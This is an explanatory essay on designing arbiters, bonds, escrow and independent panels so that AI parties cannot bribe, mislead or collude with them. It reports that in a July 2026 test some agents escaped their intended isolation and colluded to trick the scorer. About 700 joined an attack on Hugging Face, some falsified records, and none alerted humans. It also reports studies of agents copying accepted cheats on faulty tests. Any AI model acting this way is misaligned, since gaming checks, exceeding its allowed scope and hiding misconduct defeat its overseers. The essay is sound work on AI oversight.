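Adding arbiters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three arbiters each decide 10% of cases wrongly, for unrelated reasons. Their majority decision is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10%. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of model families on a panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family.

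### Cooperation without payment

Models of side contracts assume that two parties need a payment and some reason to trust each other. The AI agents in the July 2026 incident cooperated without payment and found ways to establish trust. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

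Wijk and colleagues found that many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One promised to do this, then tried to put it off, but appears to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. The investigators saw no sign of the free-riding that Olson expected in large groups.

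Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But none told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. This is worrying for a supervisor who relies on one colluder to report the others.

The incident does not show that an AI arbiter would side with an AI party. The agents had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat, and about 95% of them ran on a single model. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some circumstances, which one researcher thought might explain their behaviour. An arbiter would have a different task and nothing to gain from the party's success.

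The investigation itself offers more direct evidence about AI supervisors. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read and could not have finished in time without using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had run about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught any. The model might have been just as credulous about transcripts from an unrelated model, so this does not prove a bias towards agents run by the same model. Giving the same transcripts to judges from several developers would help to separate the two explanations.

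Vaid's experiments are more encouraging about AI reviewers than about the agents they review. In each of the 17 experiments, AI agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code that fooled the faulty test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 attempts to cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a rejected attempt in their team's record then cheated too. When an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

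If AI parties can see an arbiter's rulings, the arbiter needs to take particular care to avoid wrong acceptances, because other agents may copy what it accepts. Reversing a wrong acceptance later only partly stops the copying. In one experiment, a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had yet accepted the cheat. With one cheater and no warnings, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

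Cheating barely persisted when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents with no exposure to cheating. This is a reason to start an AI arbiter afresh for each case. The choice of model matters even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

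### Must AI systems collude?

Some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to collude against people whatever checks people set up among them. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler would have AI systems compete to propose plans and to find faults in them, while people choose between the plans. Whether the systems collude would then depend on conditions that the designer can set. The right-hand column applies Drexler's conditions to the July 2026 incident:

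| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Few | Many | About 1,200 |
| Effect of a defector | The plan survives | The plan fails | The plan survived a refusal |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Mostly one model, with similar tasks |
| Communication | Free | Narrow channels | A shared message board |
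| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Several days of visible messages |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Shared through the board |

Five of the six conditions favoured collusion, so the incident does not refute Drexler's argument. It suggests that having many participants gives little protection against collusion when they are alike and the plan can succeed despite a few refusals. OpenAI had intended the channels to be narrow, but they were not, so a designer can't take isolation for granted.

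One objection to Drexler is that systems much more capable than their designers may find unforeseen ways to cooperate if all of them would gain from it. Copies of one model may not need to communicate to do so. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may be less varied than they appear. These objections apply most strongly to a pair of systems, such as one AI party and one AI arbiter, and less to a larger group in which any member can expose the rest.

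Drexler claims that designers can build arrangements that resist collusion, so an example of a bad arrangement does not disprove his claim. Idowu and colleagues cite some experimental support from Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. These results come from today's models and can't show what much more capable ones would do. For a principal choosing arbiters now, they are a reason to choose models from different developers that share no communication channel and keep no memory between cases. Someone still has to test whether the chosen models make different mistakes.

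### Borrowing measures against human collusion

Idowu and colleagues go through the measures that people use against collusion and look for AI equivalents:

| Human measure | AI equivalent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | Developers can reissue a banned model |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Immunity or a bounty for an agent that reports others | False reports, and agents that take turns to collude and confess |
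| Audits | Complete logs, random audits, replays of past episodes | Shared training can look like coordination |
| Sealed bids and limits on information | One-off decisions, restricted messages, changing pseudonyms | Legitimate cooperation suffers too |
| Staff rotation and independent oversight | Rotating overseer models, separate teams | Too many interactions for people to review |

Idowu and colleagues mainly study AI agents that collude with each other, such as pricing programs, so some of their measures suit an arbiter better than others. Replays suit it well because an arbiter's cases are separate and an auditor can rerun any of them. Pseudonyms look weaker, since hiding a model's name did little for the medical judges. Bounties encourage false accusations, as the inspector's reward for proof did. Idowu and colleagues therefore want someone to verify each report before paying, and they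 warn that an AI agent's report may be hard to verify.

Rotating human inspectors breaks up personal relationships, which an arbiter that forgets each case does not have. AI arbiters would instead be rotated to limit how long any one bias lasts and to stop parties from learning to write submissions that suit a particular model. Switching to the same developer's next version may achieve little, because it may share most of the old version's training.

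The larger problem is that a bias from shared training leaves the same traces as a secret agreement, which Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling coordination from correlation. As with human supervisors, the difference matters more when deciding whether to punish somebody than when deciding whether to replace the arbiter.

### Contracts with a perfect enforcer

Research on contracts between AI agents usually leaves the arbiter out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies AI agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to transfer rewards to each other under set conditions. Its simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Without a contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Under a contract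 that makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other agent, an agent facing a cooperator loses 1.5 if it defects and 1 if it cooperates. Both agents therefore cooperate, and both gain by signing.

Payment in this model is automatic. Christoffersen and colleagues write that "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract", since the contract changes the agents' rewards directly. This makes sense for studying which contracts agents will learn to sign, but it leaves out the step at which a supervisor could be bribed.

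Later work with language models makes the same assumption. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games of this kind. All the models defected when they played the plain games once. Of the four remedies tested, the most effective were contracts and a mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The mediator announces its whole plan in advance and follows it exactly. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), AI traders vote on which mediator to use and are told that neither side can defect once both have delegated a trade to it.

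The contract in the prisoner's dilemma can fail if the arbiter is unreliable. Suppose that the arbiter makes a defector pay the 1.5 only with probability *p*, because it is biased, mistaken or corrupt. The expected payment is then 1.5 × *p*. Defecting saves an agent 1, whatever the other agent does, so agents keep the contract only if 1.5 × *p* is greater than 1, which means that the arbiter must make defectors pay in more than two-thirds of cases. Doubling the payment to 3 lowers this threshold to one-third, but it also doubles the amount that a defector avoids paying when the arbiter rules falsely.

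## Designing an arbiter for a rich and capable AI party

The more a party would gain from a false ruling, the more it will offer for one. An arbiter can resist only while

*k* × stake ≤ sum at risk

where the sum at risk is what the arbiter would lose by ruling falsely. It consists of the reward it would forgo, plus any bond or penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. In the inspector example the reward of 50 was the whole sum at risk, so at a transfer rate of 0.5 it protected stakes of up to 100. If the arbiter is an AI system with no use for favours, the money at risk has to belong to the people who can alter it, such as its operator.

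### One ruling for a thousand contracts

Copies of one AI agent can serve thousands of customers on the same terms. Stigler, Tirole and Laffont did not model such a party, so the calculation here extends the reward rule to a hypothetical case.

Suppose an AI agent does the contractor's work for 1,000 buyers, and a dispute arises over whether a certain kind of job counts as easy. In each contract, 100 depends on the answer. If one ruling settles the question for all the contracts, the AI party has 100,000 at stake and the arbiter needs 50,000 at risk. If the arbiter had only 50 at risk, the AI party could bribe it with a little more than 100 and keep nearly all of the 100,000.

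Something similar has happened in prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody has to rule on the result. In March 2025 a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it paid out as if there had been a deal, although no qualifying agreement existed. Holders of the digital token UMA had voted on the result, and according to *Accord* (2026) one actor with about 25% of the votes changed it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, reports that the five largest accounts held 45.6% of the votes. It adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price and so make the next attack cheaper.

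Liu and colleagues propose a rule much like the one above. If a wrong result would be worth 100,000 to an attacker and half of the votes can decide it, voters must together pledge at least 200,000, so that any half of them would lose 100,000 by cheating. Their rule has no discount for *k* because a voter can bet on the wrong result directly, so nothing is lost in the transfer. An arbiter's operator who can trade on a ruling, for example by buying shares in the AI company, should likewise be treated as having a *k* of 1.

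### Remedies compared

The buyers could limit how much one ruling decides, spread the cases over several arbiters, hold the disputed payments in escrow (an account that neither side controls), or require a bond from the AI party. The table shows each remedy applied to the 1,000 contracts, with *k* at 0.5.

| Arrangement | Party's stake in each arbiter | Sum each arbiter needs at risk | Total at risk |
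|---|---|---|---|
| One ruling for all contracts | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cap: one arbiter, 1,000 separate rulings | 100 per ruling | 50 per ruling | 50,000 |
| Ten independent arbiters, 100 contracts each | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Panel of five, majority decides everything | 33,333 per vote needed | 16,667 | 83,333 |
| One ruling, with escrow until a review that reverses 60% of false rulings | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
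| One ruling, with a party's bond of 100,000 and a 20% chance of losing it for buying the arbiter | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Caps and extra arbiters divide the total stake among operators without reducing it. They are useful when no single operator could afford to put 50,000 at risk, and ten operators are also harder to approach in secret. Escrow and the party's bond reduce the total stake by lowering what the party can expect to gain from a false ruling. The buyers could also make the AI party's pay depend less on the ruling, though this usually weakens the incentive to perform well.

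A cap works only if the arbiter has a separate 50 at risk in each ruling. Liu and colleagues deal with this problem for voters who pledge the same deposit in several markets. If a deposit of 200,000 backs ten markets at once, and a wrong result in each is worth 100,000, half of the voters could cheat in all ten, gain 1,000,000 and lose their 100,000 only once. Liu and colleagues limit how much each voter's deposit can back at the same time, and suggest sending cases too large for the whole pool to a trusted reviewer. In their simulation with Polymarket data, the payment needed to get voters to check the evidence was at most about $120 under normal assumptions for 99% of the markets that the system accepted.

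*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems through which AI agents hire and pay each other, calculates that each member of a randomly drawn panel must post a bond larger than *g*/(*tq*), where *g* is the gain from a false ruling, *t* is the number of votes the party needs and *q* is the chance that a dishonest member loses the bond. With a gain of 100,000, three votes needed and an even chance of losing the bond, each member must post about 66,700, or half that if favours lose half their value on the way. A bond sized to the case can still be too small. In *AgentCity* (2026), a plan for an economy of AI agents, seven adjudicators each post one-seventh of the job's value. If a party won over the five it needs, they would together lose only 71% of that value. The plan is therefore safe if *k*, the share of a favour's value that reaches the adjudicators, is below 0.71 and nothing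 beyond that job depends on the ruling.

Appeals let the buyers start with a small panel. In Kleros, an arbitration service that *Accord* describes, each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one. The party needs 2 of 3 votes at first, then 4 of 7, 8 of 15 and 16 of 31. If each juror has 5,000 at risk, only the panel of 31 could withstand a stake of 100,000. Most cases never get that far. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposed results in UMA's system. But an appeal doesn't help if the losing side can't tell that the ruling was wrong.

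Escrow helps because it keeps the money within reach during a review. Without a review, the arbiter's approval releases the money and the stake stays at 100,000. Sun and colleagues also point out that the cost of corrupting an evaluator who has posted no bond does not rise with the amount in escrow. None of the 12 systems and standards they examined fully ensured that approved work met the agreed requirements, and seven ensured this only in part or under extra conditions. Escrow also costs an honest party about 1,200 when 100,000 is held for 90 days at 5% interest. Liu and colleagues instead pay the winners at once and keep only the voters' deposits locked during the review.

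The AI party should forfeit its bond for buying or deceiving the arbiter, but not for losing the case. If it had to forfeit the 100,000 bond whenever it lost, its stake in the case would double to 200,000, and the arbiter would need to have 100,000 at risk. Unlike a ban, a bond still works if the developer reissues the model under a new name, because the money is already in the account.

These remedies can be combined. Suppose ten independent arbiters each decide contracts worth 10,000 to the party. The escrow review cuts that stake to 4,000, and a bond of 10,000 per arbiter with a 20% chance of forfeit cuts it to 2,000. Each arbiter then needs 1,000 at risk, for a total of 10,000, a fifth of the original sum.

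Bonds for arbiters are cheaper than rewards when cases come one after another. A reward of 50,000 would have to be paid each time an arbiter proved a claim on this scale. A bond of 100,000 with a 50% chance of discovery creates an expected loss of the same 50,000 and costs about 5,000 a year in interest. Budish (2024) similarly argues in *Trust at Scale* that cryptocurrencies that pay people continually to keep records honest must raise those payments in proportion to what an attacker could steal, like a bank that relies only on guards at its door. Budish estimates that attacks would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much if attackers also lost their equipment's value. Police and courts are cheaper still at large scale, because the same courts can deter crime at many banks. For an AI party with very large stakes, criminal liability for the people who run it and the arbiter may therefore be more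 practical than ever-larger bonds.

### When ten arbiters count as one

The table's row for ten arbiters assumes that each must be won over separately. This may be true of ten human operators, but it is doubtful for ten copies of a model. Suppose the AI party can find a way of writing its submissions that makes a particular model rule its way, and that finding it costs 20,000 in testing. With ten unrelated arbiters, the party would have to spend 20,000 on each to win 10,000, which is not worthwhile. With ten copies of one model, it spends 20,000 once and wins 100,000. The copies count as one arbiter because the same influence works on all of them. The same is true of ten different models if one engineer can alter them all.

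Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes, and converted the result into a number of independent judges with the formula

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one test, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could never bring the number above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with older models. Nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2, and cleverer ways of counting their votes hardly helped.

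Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models helps more. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A designer may have to give up some accuracy for independence, and should do so mainly when a party has a lot to gain from manipulation.

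These studies measured honest mistakes, but a rich and capable party would look for mistakes to exploit. Whether two models err on the same questions may not predict whether the same misleading submission would fool both. A designer can test this by hiring people to write misleading submissions against one arbiter and then giving those submissions to the others. If most of them also mislead the other arbiters, the designer should count the arbiters as one when setting the sum at risk.

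### An AI party that can hide the evidence

A capable AI party may not need to influence the arbiter at all if it can keep the evidence out of sight. In the inspector example, an inspector found proof on 60% of easy jobs. If the AI party's records are so long or so well arranged that an arbiter finds proof on only 10%, the buyer gets much less for its money:

| Chance of finding proof on an easy job | Saving per job | Rewards per job | Left for the buyer |
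|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Better pay can't recover much of this. With a 10% chance of finding evidence, even an arbiter that needed no reward would save only 5 per job, so the best possible pay scheme is worth 2.5 more than the current one. Doubling the reward to 100 would use up the whole saving, unless it led the arbiter to search much more thoroughly. Better evidence would add more. If activity logs raised the chance from 10% to 40%, they would add 7.5 per job, so the buyer should be willing to spend up to that much on them. Someone other than the AI party has to keep the logs, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in the July 2026 incident.

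The buyer can also require the AI party to disclose anything that bears on the price, and fine it if an undisclosed document turns up. Suppose one hidden document in four is found, and the party then repays the 100 and pays the fine. Hiding a document gains the party 0.75 × 100 = 75 on average before the fine, so the fine must be at least 300 to cancel that gain. Once someone finds a document, the party stands to lose 400 and would pay the finder up to that much to keep quiet. Like the inspector's checker, whoever looks for hidden documents therefore needs a promised reward, here 200.

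The most powerful change would be to shift the burden of proof, so that the buyer pays 200 unless the AI party proves that the job was hard. An AI agent, unlike some human contractors, can document its work cheaply. Suppose documentation costs 2 per hard job and succeeds 95% of the time. The buyer would have to pay about 307 for a proven hard job for the party to cover its costs on average. The average price would be 251, saving 49 per job before the cost of checking the documents.

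The rule removes the AI party's incentive to hide evidence but gives it an incentive to forge evidence, and a party capable of hiding it may also be capable of forging it. The buyer loses a little over 5 per job for every 10% of easy jobs on which the arbiter accepts forged proof. The rule therefore works best when the proof comes from a source the AI party cannot tamper with, such as an outside laboratory or the buyer's own sensors.

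### Setting rival parties against each other

Someone with an interest in finding evidence can do some of the arbiter's searching. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans searching for evidence can be better than one neutral investigator. The argument concerns investigators whose pay can depend only on the final decision. A lawyer's fee, for example, may depend on whether the client wins, but a contract that pays for the quality of the evidence is hard to write.

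Suppose the decision can favour the buyer, favour the AI party or split the difference. Searching for evidence on either side takes 12 units of effort and succeeds with probability 0.6. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the arbiter splits the difference, as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who is paid only when the decision favours one side or the other has a 60% chance of being paid after searching on one side. Searching on both doubles the effort and lowers the chance to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so the investigator will search on only one side.

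Each of two advocates is paid only if its own side wins, which happens when it finds evidence and its rival does not. The probability of this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so a fee of 12 ÷ 0.24 = 50 just covers the cost of searching, and both sides of the case get a proper search. Tirole noted in 1993 that one investigator would do equally well if the principal could pay for each piece of evidence, here at 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Paying for evidence is therefore simpler than using advocates when the evidence is as definite as a delivery note, but advocates are more useful for questions such as whether work was satisfactory.

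Partisans have their own drawbacks. Tirole pointed out that an advocate who finds evidence against its own side will hide it, so the arbiter may split the difference when a neutral investigator would have revealed that one side was right. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) found that advocates who search one after the other can cost less than advocates who search at the same time, because the principal can set the later one's fee according to what the earlier one found. However, the decision is slower or the search less thorough. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) models parties who already have the information and speak publicly in turn. The first speaker's report determines how much the second has to prove, and in the model both end up telling the truth, even if they could collude.

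The scheme works badly when one side is much richer. In the example, each side wins 24% of cases and they split the difference in the rest. If the AI party's advocate finds evidence 90% of the time and the buyer's only 10%, the AI party wins 81% of cases and the buyer 1%, although both sides had equally good evidence to find. The philosopher Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, argues that an adversarial legal system needs both sides to have adequate and roughly equal legal representation.

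Limiting both sides to submissions of the same length addresses part of a rich and capable party's advantage. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two opposed advocates who choose which evidence to reveal. When there is plenty of evidence, giving them equal exposure can lead to the correct decision, even if one reveals much less of its evidence than the other. But this assumes that both sides have evidence to choose from, so a page limit doesn't help a buyer who can't afford to look for evidence.

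Dividing a dispute into 1,000 small rulings makes the imbalance worse. Each buyer then has 100 at stake and would spend no more than that on a case, while the AI party can reuse the same research in all 1,000. The buyers can solve this by sharing an advocate while keeping the rulings separate. A compulsory fee of 10 per contract would raise 10,000 and prevent free riding. The advocate would need supervision too, because the AI party could gain a great deal from paying it to argue badly. An AI advocate should not be a copy of the model that acts for the other side.

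### A checklist

The steps follow the order in which a designer needs the answers, since nobody can set the sum at risk without knowing the stakes.

| Step | What to do | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List who would gain from controlling the arbiter, and count every contract that one ruling affects | A party spends more on a case than the case is worth |
| 2 | Reduce the stake with caps, escrow and a bond from the party | Other contracts simply follow the latest ruling, or payments leave escrow before any review |
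| 3 | Take the arbiter's appointment and pay out of the party's hands | Arbiters who rule against the party get less work |
| 4 | Secure the evidence with outside logs, a duty to disclose and the burden of proof | More cases end for lack of evidence, or files get longer |
| 5 | Pay for an advocate for the weaker side | The party's submissions go unanswered |
| 6 | Set the rewards, bonds and penalties of everyone who can alter a ruling | Stakes have grown and the sum at risk has not, or one bond covers several open cases |
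| 7 | Test the arbiters with planted cases, sent through the operator like real ones | Rulings change with the parties' names or wording, or one trick works on several arbiters |
| 8 | Offer an appeal and re-examine random rulings | Nobody appeals, or re-examination keeps finding errors in the same party's favour |

Fewer findings against an AI party can be a sign of failure, but they may also mean that the party has started to behave better. Planted cases help to tell the difference. In step 7, the wording deserves as much attention as the names. Sun and colleagues require, among other things, that an agent's judgement stay the same when the other party describes the same facts differently. Designers can check this by having someone reword real submissions without changing the facts.

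If a step fails, the designer should return to the earliest step that could explain it. For example, if more cases lack evidence, the party may have started hiding records (step 4), or it may have grown so much that hiding them is now worth the trouble (step 1).

### What no payment scheme can fix

Payment cannot protect an arbiter that a party can mislead. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) studies advisers whose pay depends on an evaluator's score. If an adviser has an outside interest in the decision, a large enough increase in pay for good advice will outweigh it. But if the adviser can manipulate the evaluator by more than a certain amount, raising the pay only makes manipulation more profitable. Similarly, larger bonds for an AI arbiter's operator help against submissions that fool the model only by giving the operator a reason to test it. Payment also cannot remove a bias that the arbiter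 acquired in training, and threats from a powerful party reduce the value of any reward for honesty.

Money also cannot solve the problem of a vague contract. Liu and colleagues assume that each market has a correct answer that voters can find from public evidence. If a contract requires "reasonable" work and two honest arbiters would disagree about what that means, nobody can show that a ruling was false, so nobody can fairly take away a bond. The buyers have to fix this when they write the contract.

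The design also needs a final reviewer. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove depends on someone appealing every manipulated result and on the final reviewer deciding correctly. The principal can pay that reviewer well and choose one with no ties to the parties, but adding another reviewer would raise the same question of whether the new one decides correctly.

A bond deters false rulings less when the AI party can out-think the final reviewer, because the operator's expected loss depends on the chance of discovery. For an expected loss of 50,000, the operator must post a bond of 100,000 if reviewers would discover half of its false rulings, and 1,000,000 if they would discover 5%. If they would discover none, no bond is large enough. Buyers' only protection is then to refuse contracts whose performance nobody but the AI party can check.
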